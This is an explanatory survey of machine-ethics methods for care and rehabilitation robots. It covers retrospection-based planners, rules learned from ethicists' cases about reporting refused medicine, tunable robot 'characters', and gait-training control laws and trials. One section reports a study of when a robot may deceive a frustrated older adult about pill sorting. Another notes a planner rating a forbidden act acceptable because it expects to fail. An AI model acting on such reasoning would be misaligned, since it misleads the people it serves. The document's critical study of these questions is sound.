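The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed judging such choices by *hypothetical retrospection*. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each important possible outcome and asks whether the decision was flawed, given what anyone could have known at the time. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the idea into a program. They explain it with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone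 who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice because she had a good chance of something far better than an apple, while someone who takes the apple has to admit that she passed up that chance.

Kolker and colleagues call such an admission *negative retrospection*. They avoid the word "regret" because people often regret things they couldn't have foreseen, whereas negative retrospection means the decision itself was faulty. An ideal choice leads to no negative retrospection, whatever happens.

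### The lost insulin

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method from single actions to policies. In their example, an old dilemma, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. New insulin will reach Hal in two hours, and in each hour he waits he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. His chance of surviving the wait is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

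If each death scores −10, the two policies have these possible outcomes:

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected utility of waiting is

0.84 × (−10) = −8.4,

and the expected utility of stealing is

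0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−20) = −5.

For each outcome, the program forms an argument that the policy leading to it was right. One argument *attacks* another if, under the same moral theory, it comes from a better outcome and its policy was already better in expectation. An attack represents negative retrospection.

Under utilitarianism, the argument from "Hal stole and both lived" attacks the argument from "Hal waited and died". The argument from "Hal waited and lived" can't attack the one from "Hal stole and both died", even though its outcome is far better, because waiting was the worse choice given the odds. Stealing is therefore still defensible even when both die.

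The designer can add other moral theories. Under an absolute rule against theft, every argument for waiting attacks every argument for stealing. The program then calculates each policy's *non-acceptability*. For each theory, this is the probability that the policy ends in an outcome whose argument comes under attack, and the program adds the results across theories. It chooses the policy with the lowest total:

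| Moral theories | Non-acceptability of waiting | Non-acceptability of stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism alone | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Utilitarianism and no theft, ranked equally | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |

If utilitarianism is the only theory, the program always picks the policy with the highest expected utility, because nothing can attack that policy. Retrospection explains the choice but can change it only if the designer adds another theory.

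With the rule against theft in place, Hal accepts an 84 per cent chance of death to avoid breaking the law. Non-acceptability measures how likely a justified complaint is, not how serious it is, so a certain theft counts for more than a probable death. The same problem arises in the appendectomy example. If "never cut a person" ranks equally with the patient's welfare, operating has a non-acceptability of 1 and waiting has 0.6, the chance of a rupture in the earlier invented example, so the robot waits. To make it operate, the designer would have to rank the patient's welfare above the rule, using the lexicographic ranking that the planner also allows.

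### The planner's results and limits

Kolker and colleagues' experiment uses a longer version of the story, with ten-minute time steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step without insulin, and Carla has a 10 per cent chance once he has taken hers. Hal may be caught on the way to her house. While searching it, he can leave her a large payment, which has a 70 per cent chance of covering the insulin, or a small one, which has a 10 per cent chance.

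The planner first discards policies that are no better than another by any theory and worse by at least one. It then compares the remaining policies through their arguments. The table gives its choices with different moral theories and the average time over five runs on a 2020 laptop:

| Moral theories | Choice | Non-acceptability | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
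| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Both equal, plus no theft | Steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal's welfare first, plus no theft without compensation | Steal and leave the large payment | 0.147 | 77.0 |

Unlike in the two-hour version, Hal steals here even when the rule against theft has equal rank, probably because he often dies before he finds the insulin. A policy of trying to steal therefore seldom ends in theft, and adding the rule raises the policy's non-acceptability by only 0.128. A robot could similarly rate a forbidden act as acceptable because it expects to fail at it.

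When Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally, stealing still has a non-acceptability of 0.109. Kolker and colleagues suggest that this comes from cases where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their own rules indicate that it comes from objections based on Carla's welfare. Stealing gives Hal better prospects, so the rules allow no argument against it based on his welfare. The figure also falls to zero when his welfare ranks above hers, as it would if the objections were based on her welfare.

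Two further runs gave every step a cost and capped the expected total. Kolker and colleagues added this budget because an ethical program might otherwise never finish its job, like an investment manager that donates to charity until the business is bankrupt. The planner chose the best policy for Carla within the budget. It also returns the least objectionable policy when every option is objectionable, whereas a method based on strict limits may return no policy.

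The planner handles uncertainty better than the double-effect programs, but it assesses a choice in hindsight only from the end of each course of events. Hansson's original method also assesses it from moments along the way, such as the night after an operation, when the patient is in pain and doesn't yet know whether it worked. The planner can count that pain in the total, but it doesn't construct an argument from her point of view that night.

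Kolker and colleagues describe their moral theories as simple, and they expect the planner's time and memory needs to grow exponentially as problems get larger. The insulin experiment had only 286 combinations of situation and time. They recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest making it faster by looking fewer steps ahead or sampling some of the possible futures. Sampling would be risky for a surgical robot because it could miss a rare, fatal complication.

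## Learning the balance from judged cases: care robots and refused medicine

Before the planner could decide whether Hal may take Carla's insulin, someone had to rank a man's life and the rule against theft. Most people find it easier to judge a particular case than to rank principles in the abstract. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson therefore start with cases on which ethicists agree and have a program work out a rule that fits them.

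The main example is a robot that reminds a patient to take his medicine. If he refuses, the robot can accept his decision or notify an overseer, such as a nurse or doctor. Notifying someone goes against his wishes immediately, while any benefit to his health comes later. Much less is at stake than in surgery, but a care robot might face this choice several times a day.

### From cases to a rule

The method uses prima facie duties, which can override one another. The three that apply to refused medicine are to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy (the right to make their own decisions). Each action gets a score for each duty, positive if it meets the duty and negative if it breaks it. Scores run from −1 to 1 for harm and autonomy, and from −2 to 2 for doing good.

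Each case records the difference between two actions' scores. Suppose missing a dose will harm the patient. Notifying scores 1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and 1. Notifying is therefore 2 points better on preventing harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. If the ethicists would notify, the program learns that preventing this much harm justifies this much loss of autonomy.

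The GenEth program (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts learning from a useless rule, under which every action is better than every other. Each case then supplies one comparison that the rule must accept and its reverse, which the rule must reject. The program tightens the rule until it rejects all the reversed comparisons. If the tighter rule also rejects a correct comparison, the program adds an alternative condition that accepts it.

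One example is a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and an ethicist judges that she should stay in control. From this case alone, the program derives the rule that the car should never reduce the driver's autonomy. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of her lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist judges that the car should take over. The program then adds a condition that lets the car take over if doing so would keep it in its lane better.

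The program also detects contradictions, where two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts. A contradiction means that either a duty is missing or a scale is too coarse. The ethicist then has to say what makes the cases different, which someone adjusting weights by intuition might never do.

### When the robot should notify someone

For refused medicine, the learned rule ranks notifying above not notifying if

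Δharm ≥ 1, or

Δbenefit ≥ 3, or

Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

Each Δ is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying. A positive Δharm therefore means that notifying prevents more harm.

The table applies the rule to two cases in which a patient refuses medicine, with scores that follow the method. In the first, the medicine would only make him more comfortable. In the second, he will soon come to harm without it.

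| | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only: notify | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Comfort only: don't notify | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Harm is near: notify | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harm is near: don't notify | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | 2 | 2 | −2 |

When only comfort is at stake, notifying the overseer meets none of the conditions. Swapping the two actions changes the differences to 0, −2 and 2, which meet the three-part condition, so the robot accepts the refusal. When harm is near, Δharm is 2, and the robot notifies the overseer.

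The condition on harm doesn't include autonomy, so once enough harm is at stake, the robot notifies someone however well considered the patient's reasons for refusing are. The harm scale is also so coarse that an afternoon of pain and a fatal seizure could both score −1, although most people would accept far more intrusion to prevent the seizure.

### How the scores change during the day

A refusal that is harmless at ten o'clock may be dangerous by the afternoon. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, an article by the same researchers, lists what a doctor has to tell the robot to allow for this:

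- when the patient should take the medicine
- the most harm that could result from missing it, and how long that harm would take to occur
- the most good the medicine could do, and how long it would take for the patient to lose that benefit

The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes. Suppose a dose is due at 10:00 and the harm from missing it reaches the maximum score of 1 after four hours. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the harm score rises steadily and counts equally in favour of notifying the doctor and against not notifying. Δharm is then 0 at 10:00, 0.5 at 11:00 and 1 at noon, when the two options tie. After noon, the robot notifies the doctor. If the harm took ten hours to reach its maximum, the robot would wait until 15:00. For a medicine that only adds a little comfort, Δbenefit never rises above 2, so the robot never reports the refusal.

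Because the doctor has made the forecast, the robot can look hours ahead without a simulator or a discount factor. Waiting is sensible because the patient may still change his mind, and then nobody has to override him. But the forecast is for a typical missed dose. If he vomited after breakfast and lost his earlier tablets too, noon could be too late, and the robot wouldn't know.

The doctor's figures also have to allow for uncertainty. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to whatever part of the system supplies the scores. Someone therefore has to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of a stroke counts as more or less harm than a headache that is sure to happen before the rule can compare either harm with the patient's autonomy.

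Once scores can fall between whole numbers, the learned rule also differs from a weighted sum because it never lets two moderate reasons add up to a sufficient one. Suppose notifying is 0.8 points better on harm, 2.5 better on doing good and 2 worse on autonomy. Neither improvement reaches its threshold, so the robot doesn't notify anyone. A sum with weights of 6, 2 and 3 has the same thresholds when only one duty favours notifying, but here it gives 4.8 + 5 − 6 = 3.8, so the robot would notify someone. Anderson and Anderson reject fixed weights because they found that weights couldn't capture how the duties interact. They also want people to be able to trace each decision to a condition in the rule and to the cases behind it.

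### From one reminder to a day's work

The researchers put the rule into a Nao, the same kind of robot Vanderelst and Winfield used. According to Scientific American, it could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to him and e-mail the overseer if necessary. The researchers call this a first demonstration and believe the Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

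Anderson and Anderson also imagine a more capable robot called ETHEL, short for "Ethical Eldercare Robot", working in an assisted living facility. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is talking with someone and promises to take it later, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. Before the second reminder, a doctor warns that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains the problem, and when he still doesn't agree, it tells a nurse. When the robot's battery runs low, its duty to maintain itself eventually outranks its other duties, and it goes to recharge.

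A later version had six actions and seven duties. Ten facts about the situation, such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning", determined the scores. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give an example in which three of the duties, including preventing harm, score 0 for every action. The other four have these scores:

| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready for work | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
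|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. The new action, warning him, goes against his autonomy half as much as notifying the overseer, and gives him a chance to take the medicine before the robot tells anyone else that he refused it. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that they ran the method on both a simulated robot and a real one.

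### The Ethical Turing Test

To check the learned rules, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Their "Ethical Turing Test" compares the program's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the dilemmas, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

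The result is less impressive than it looks because about 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists, who agreed with the program every time, also worked on the project. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. One of the other ethicists agreed with the program on only 75 per cent of the questions.

Anderson and Anderson expect to improve the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This might remove misunderstandings, but it could also steer the ethicists towards the program's answer, because a question that already describes a refusal as harmful leaves them much less to judge. The test also doesn't cover recognising that harm is near, which may be the hard part in a care home.

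The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson think robots are unlikely to work in this domain because it is too sensitive. But a robot that warns a patient after he refuses his tablets is also trying to change his mind about treatment.

### Should a robot challenge a refusal?

The debate over whether machines should make moral choices matters less for this robot than for most, because it can only remind, warn and report. The objections to this robot are about whose judgments it learns from and what it counts as respecting a patient.

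In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough to train a machine. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's judgments, and argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence on professionals is indirect, because the review they cite is about whether ethicists live by their stated beliefs, not whether they judge cases well.

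The method also can't settle cases where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines shouldn't make decisions in such cases. Anderson and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Hooker and Kim respond that not choosing is itself a choice. For example, a medicine robot that does nothing until ethicists agree has in effect accepted the patient's refusal.

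Hooker and Kim also think the scores misrepresent autonomy. Suppose violating one person's autonomy would bring 1 point of benefit to each of 10,000 others. A score of −10,001 for the violation would be needed to protect her, although −2 is enough when only one other person benefits. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth so much more because more people would gain from violating it. The problem doesn't arise when the patient is the only person affected, but it would if he refused antibiotics and could infect the whole ward.

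They even deny that notifying a doctor violates the patient's autonomy. In their view, a robot violates autonomy only if it interferes with something a person plans to do, and a patient who would prefer the doctor not to know has no such plan. By their principles, the robot should report a refusal even when only comfort is at stake, because they assume that reporting does more good. If the institution punishes refusals by withdrawing privileges, however, the patient must have given informed consent to this, which means that he understands what will happen and had realistic alternatives to agreeing.

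This definition of autonomy seems too narrow. If the robot reports a refusal that the patient wants to keep private, he loses control over who knows about it, even if nobody stops him from doing anything. But applying their point about consent would improve the Andersons' robot. If the patient decides in advance which refusals may be reported, the robot no longer has to rely on a panel's view of how much his privacy matters.

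A competent adult can normally refuse treatment even if refusing is dangerous. Hooker and Kim quote an earlier rule from the same research, under which a health worker should challenge a patient's decision only if "it isn't fully autonomous" and would cause harm or a severe loss of benefit. The robot's rule has no condition about autonomy, and Scientific American describes the patient as a competent adult. The robot may therefore challenge a decision that a health worker following the earlier rule would accept.

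One defence of reporting a refusal is that it doesn't force the patient to take the medicine, but brings in someone who can ask why he refused and whether he understands the risk. Many patients need that help. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a greater loss of mental ability than ageing normally brings. A robot may be unable to tell whether such a patient has made a decision or forgotten the question. That uncertainty is a good reason to call a nurse, but it doesn't justify the nurse insisting that the patient take the medicine.

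### Robots with an adjustable character

Care homes differ in how much risk they let residents take, so a single rule may not suit them all. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a medicine robot with three adjustable settings: the weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, the weight it gives to her wellbeing, and the amount of risk it accepts. They call the combination of settings the robot's character.

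In one dilemma, a resident postpones a medicine reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, report her to a care worker immediately, or just record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reviews several times a week. A built-in rule requires it to report her. It can break the rule only if judgments of similar cases support doing so and the result fits its character. An elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience supplied the judgments.

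The robot scores autonomy at 1 for obeying the resident, 0.5 for recording the missed dose and −0.7 for reporting it. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower than the one before, so the seventh counts as badly as a report. The table shows what four characters did when the medicine was a painkiller and missing it did little harm:

| Robot's character | No earlier missed doses | Two earlier missed doses |
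|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Records after two follow-ups | Records after one follow-up |
| Moderate, leaning towards autonomy | Records after two follow-ups | Keeps reminding |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reports after the second false acknowledgement | Reports after the first |

With insulin, where a missed dose could be fatal, all four robots reported the first false acknowledgement. Character therefore mattered mainly when little was at stake, which is when a resident's wishes should have the most influence. But the settings can have odd effects. The cautious robot that values autonomy wouldn't risk recording the dose and leaving the resident alone, so it nagged her until the simulation ended.

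Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in six cases on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The 48 ratings averaged 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept reminding a resident who had already missed two painkillers.

Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account, so a robot could score well by behaving as its settings implied. One ethicist gave the two robots that most favoured autonomy only a 3 for reporting missed blood-pressure tablets, reasoning that they should have ignored the expert to stay in character. The ratings therefore don't show whether the robots treated residents well, or whether anyone should choose such a character for a robot.

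Ramanayake and Nallur expect the institution to choose the settings, although the resident is the one affected by them. They also acknowledge that some combinations are impossible. For example, a resident who fears pain more than a stroke might want the robot to report a missed painkiller quickly but only record a missed blood-pressure tablet, and no setting makes it do both.

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), an earlier paper in the same line of work, simulates a resident who tells the robot not to follow her into the bathroom, where she usually spends about 10 minutes. The robot strongly favours wellbeing, so after about 15 minutes it disobeys and tries to check on her. This could save her life if she has collapsed, whereas a comparison robot that only follows rules would wait outside indefinitely. In another run she is just taking longer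 than usual, and the robot violates her autonomy without any benefit.

The robot has the same information at the 15-minute mark in both runs, so going in isn't necessarily a mistake even when she turns out to be fine. The clearer problem is that the robot can only stay outside, go in or recharge. If it could knock and ask whether she is all right, it would usually find out with almost no intrusion.

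### Lying about the pills

A robot that helps people with medicine may also have to choose between honesty and comfort. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked whether it is acceptable to deceive a frustrated older adult to keep her engaged in learning to sort pills. The deception spares her distress now but could lead her to take the wrong pills later, which reverses the usual trade of short-term harm for long-term benefit.

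They compared this with letting a frustrated child win at Connect Four, where the only obvious risk is more frustration. They collected answers from 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. The experts answered according to five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and could say they were uncertain.

When the adult and the child had each made one mistake, only the experts' answers under the ethics of care, a theory centred on relationships, differed significantly between the two situations, and they were stricter about deceiving the adult. When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public and the experts under four of the five theories were significantly stricter about deceiving the adult.

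So people seem to object more to a comforting lie when it hides a serious danger. But the tests only compare the two situations, and don't measure what share of people would accept lying about pills. Chen and colleagues also left out the experts' uncertain answers, which made up 22 per cent of their answers for pill sorting and 38 per cent for the game. This uncertainty matters for a robot that learns from agreed cases, because it shows which cases the robot shouldn't learn from yet.

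### What a robot on sale in 2026 does

ElliQ is a talking companion robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen. In 2026, Washington State began paying for it through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how its manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, wants it to behave. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one of them as chief executive.

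ElliQ can track a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. If a caregiver suggests a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees. But if she connects ElliQ to her health professionals, they set the medication instructions.

Berlinger and colleagues don't say whether ElliQ repeats a medicine reminder that a user ignores, how often it does so, or whether it ever tells anyone. Under the company's code of ethics, ElliQ may share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission", and it limits how often it starts a conversation each day. It could report a missed dose only if the user had allowed this beforehand, much as Hooker and Kim recommend, and it couldn't keep repeating the reminder like the cautious robot in the simulation.

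ElliQ's developers also asked whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have any claim on the user's data, and decided that the user should control it. A daughter who buys ElliQ to make sure her father takes his heart tablets may never learn that he has stopped, unless he lets the robot tell her.

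## Rehabilitation robots that make the patient work

Unlike ElliQ, a rehabilitation robot can move a patient's legs, so its designer has to decide how much of the work to leave to the patient. If the robot carries a stroke patient's leg through every step, she walks smoothly and is unlikely to trip, but she may learn little. If it helps less, she makes more mistakes, tires sooner and may get discouraged. She puts up with the effort and frustration now in the hope of walking better next year without the robot.

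A robot has good reasons to help the patient a lot. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, explain that help can make practice safer, stretch stiff muscles, fit more movements into a session and keep patients motivated. One stroke patient in their research asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

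But patients often put in less effort when the robot helps more. The same review describes people with spinal cord injuries who used 60 per cent less energy walking in a stiff gait-training robot than when therapists helped them by hand. Therapists try to avoid this by giving only as much help as the patient needs, and engineers have tried to make robots do the same, an approach called *assist-as-needed*.

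### A force that fades

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, turned this principle into a control law. They attached a light robot to the left leg of each of ten healthy people on a treadmill. To imitate the effect of an injury, the robot pushed the leg upwards as it swung forward, with a peak force of about 6 per cent of body weight, which made the person step too high. The robot could also help by cancelling part of the push.

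Leaving out a term that depends on the push itself, the law sets the assistance for the next step as

R(next) = f × R(last) − g × e(last).

R is the assistance force, and e is the error, which here is how much too high the last step was. The *forgetting factor* f is the fraction of the last force that the robot keeps, and g sets how strongly it corrects an error. Because of the minus sign, a step that is too high brings a downward force.

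If f is 0.9, ten error-free steps in a row reduce the assistance to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of its starting value. A step with an error restores some of it. If f is 1, the assistance stays the same however well the patient does. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer report that an early adaptive program for the MIT-Manus, an arm-training robot, had a forgetting factor of 1.

Emken and colleagues derived their law by minimising a weighted sum of error and assistance on the next step:

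J = ½e² + ½λR².

The weight λ sets how heavily assistance counts. If the leg behaves like a spring with stiffness K, each extra newton of assistance moves it by 1/K centimetres. The sum is lowest when the gain from a smaller error balances the penalty for more assistance, which happens when R = −e/(λK).

The robot can't measure the next error in advance, so it predicts it from the last error and the last forces. The prediction uses a model of how people adapt, in which a walker's own corrective muscle force also fades when there is no error, by a factor f_H at each step. Putting this prediction into the balance gives the law above, with

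f = f_H / (1 + λK²).

In earlier experiments, f_H averaged 0.76 and K averaged 3 newtons per centimetre. Emken and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which gives an f of 0.4. After three error-free steps, the assistance falls to about 6 per cent of its starting level.

The sum J covers only the next step and has no term for learning or recovery. The penalty on assistance stands in for the later benefit, assuming that a patient learns more when the robot helps less. The value of λ therefore determines how much error a patient must tolerate now for the sake of her recovery. Emken and colleagues chose that value because it gave a reasonable balance between error and force in simulation. They acknowledge that their law is technically optimal but not necessarily optimal as therapy.

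### When the robot lets go too slowly

A robot that cuts its assistance by 65 per cent over ten error-free steps still withdraws more slowly than the walker. With f_H at 0.76, the walker's own effort would fall to about 6 per cent of its initial level over the same steps, leaving the robot to do the work.

Emken and colleagues tested an f of 0.9 on four of their walkers as a deliberately bad setting. Once their walking had settled, the robot was cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the push, so most of them had almost nothing left to learn. In the formula, f can exceed f_H only if λ is negative, which rewards the robot for helping in itself. Any positive λ makes the robot reduce its force faster than the walker does.

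A patient who relaxes in this way isn't necessarily being lazy. Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues, in *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, found that a person's movement system can be modelled as minimising a weighted sum of error and effort. If a robot keeps the error small whatever the person does, the person can lower that sum only by making less effort.

With the intended setting, the walkers' first errors were much smaller than without help. The assistance shrank as they learned but never reached zero, partly because the robot kept reacting to normal variation in their steps. The team therefore made the robot largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of each walker's usual step height, a range that averaged about 4 centimetres either way. The assistance then faded to zero for all ten people.

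To check what the walkers had learned, the researchers switched off the push without warning. A walker who has learned to resist it keeps resisting for a moment, so the step errs in the opposite direction. After practice with the improved law, this after-effect was not significantly different from the one after practice without help. The walkers had learned to resist the full push while making smaller errors during practice, though Emken and colleagues warn that assistance may slow learning.

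If the band were set the same way for a stroke patient whose step height varied twice as much, the robot would ignore errors of nearly 8 centimetres, and a foot that low could catch on the ground. The healthy walkers didn't face this danger because the team had chosen to push their feet upward to avoid tripping them. A robot for patients would need a hard limit on how low the foot may go, however variable the patient's steps are.

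Patients seem to work harder when the robot gradually forgets how much help to give. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe an arm robot that learned how much force each stroke patient needed, and the patients then let it do most of the lifting. When engineers added a forgetting factor, the patients put in more effort and their movements became only slightly less accurate.

### Making errors larger on purpose

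If people learn from their errors, a robot might teach them faster by making the errors bigger. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer discuss experiments in which a robot pushed stroke patients' arms further off course as they reached. For at least a while after the force stopped, the patients reached in straighter lines than after training that reduced their errors. In another experiment, a treadmill with two belts exaggerated patients' uneven walking, and some then walked more evenly for a while.

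An error-enlarging controller reverses the sign of the correction, so the force grows as the limb moves further from its target. Suppose an outside force of D newtons pushes a limb with stiffness K, and the robot adds k newtons for every centimetre of error. The error settles at

e = D / (K − k).

With D at 6 and K at 3, the error is 2 centimetres without the robot. It rises to 3 centimetres when k is 1 and to 6 when k is 2. When k reaches 3, the robot cancels the limb's stiffness completely, and the limb keeps moving until something stops it. Stiffness and weakness differ between patients, so a setting that is safe for one patient could be dangerous for another. Such a robot needs hard limits on its force and on how far it can move the limb, as well as the usual limits on pain.

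Emken and colleagues used a push that they had found would disturb a step without causing a stumble, and every walker wore a harness to catch a fall. They suggest enlarging errors only in tasks where a big mistake poses no substantial risk to safety or motivation. That rules out walking without a harness but might allow reaching across a table.

A safer method is to enlarge only the error that the patient sees, so the robot doesn't have to push anyone off course. *Recent trends in robot-assisted therapy environments to improve real-life functional performance* describes a pinching exercise that used this kind of visual distortion and improved people's performance. Patients who think they are failing may still become discouraged.

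Most of this evidence concerns short-lived changes after brief training. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found only one randomised trial that compared making movements harder with making them easier. In that trial, one group of people with long-standing strokes trained against resistance from the MIT-Manus and another trained with its help. Both groups improved, and the amount of improvement did not differ significantly.

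### Walking with a robot or with a therapist

Trials in patients show whether the effort helps later. *Effect of exoskeleton-assisted Body Weight-Supported Treadmill Training on gait function* summarises a 2008 trial by Hornby and colleagues of 48 people with long-standing strokes who could walk slowly without help. Half trained in the Lokomat, a robot that moves both legs in a symmetrical pattern, and half with a therapist who helped by hand. Each person had twelve 30-minute sessions. Average walking speed rose by 0.07 metres per second with the robot and by 0.13 with the therapist.

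Hornby told HealthDay, in *Stroke Survivors Walk Better With Human Help*, that patients may learn better when they can make and correct mistakes. He also thought they worked harder with therapists, because the robot moved their legs for them throughout. According to The Daily Star's *Human touch helps stroke survivors regain mobility*, the improvements lasted up to six months, and the researchers suggested a robot might be more useful for people who couldn't walk at all.

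A German trial supports that suggestion. *Repetitive locomotor training and physiotherapy improve walking and basic activities* describes 155 patients who had had a stroke less than 60 days earlier and couldn't walk. Every weekday for four weeks, one group had 20 minutes on a walking machine and 25 minutes of physiotherapy, while the other had 45 minutes of physiotherapy. In *Locomotor training in subacute stroke patients*, Werner, Pohl and colleagues report that the machine group ended up significantly better at walking and everyday activities. They attribute this to more intensive practice in the same time.

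The two results are compatible. If a patient can already walk, a robot that moves her legs takes away work she could have done herself, but if she can't, it lets her take hundreds of steps she otherwise wouldn't. More practice needn't feel harder. *Towards more effective robotic gait training for stroke rehabilitation* notes that patients on a walking machine rated their exertion lower than patients who practised walking over ground, although both groups improved more than patients who had only conventional therapy.

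The largest body of evidence comes from *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke*, in which Mehrholz, Kugler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 trials with 4,224 participants. They found that adding a walking machine to physiotherapy multiplied the odds of walking independently at the end of training by 1.65. About one more person walked independently for every nine who trained with a machine. Walking speed rose by only 0.05 metres per second more than in the comparison groups, and the distance covered in six minutes by only 11 metres more.

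Whether this benefit lasts is uncertain. At later follow-up, the odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.64, but it came from only eight trials with 569 people, and the plausible range of 0.77 to 3.48 means the benefit may have lasted in full or disappeared. Cochrane's *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better*, a plain-language summary of the review, adds that most training lasted three to four weeks and that many trials were small or of poor quality, which may have made the benefits look larger than they are.

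Trials published in 2026 disagree in a similar way. In *Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke*, Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 patients to robot training plus physiotherapy or to the same total time in physiotherapy alone. Both groups improved over four weeks. The robot group was no better at walking or everyday activities, but its members rated their own health as more improved. Many participants could already walk fairly well. Among those treated within six months of their stroke, the median starting score was 4 on a walking scale with a maximum of 5, which left little room for improvement.

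Najsrova, Fiedorova and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-assisted gait training yields superior functional gains in non-ambulatory subacute stroke patients*, found an advantage for robot-assisted training in people who couldn't walk. In *Effects of Robot-Assisted Gait Training on Stage-Based Lower Limb Motor Recovery*, a trial with 15 patients in each group, more patients in the robot group than in the comparison group moved up at least one stage on a scale of leg recovery, though the comparison group improved too.

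### Stronger movements but no more useful an arm

The clearest test of an arm robot is RATULS, a British trial with 770 stroke patients. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, randomly assigned patients to the MIT-Manus, to extra therapy in which they practised everyday tasks, or to usual care. Sessions of robot training and extra therapy lasted 45 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. The robot adjusted its help to each patient's ability.

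The main measure was success on a 57-point test of grasping, gripping, pinching and moving the arm. Success meant improving by 3 to 6 points, with a lower target for patients who started with less movement.

| | Robot | Extra therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 3 months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Success at 6 months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Average arm pain at 3 months (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
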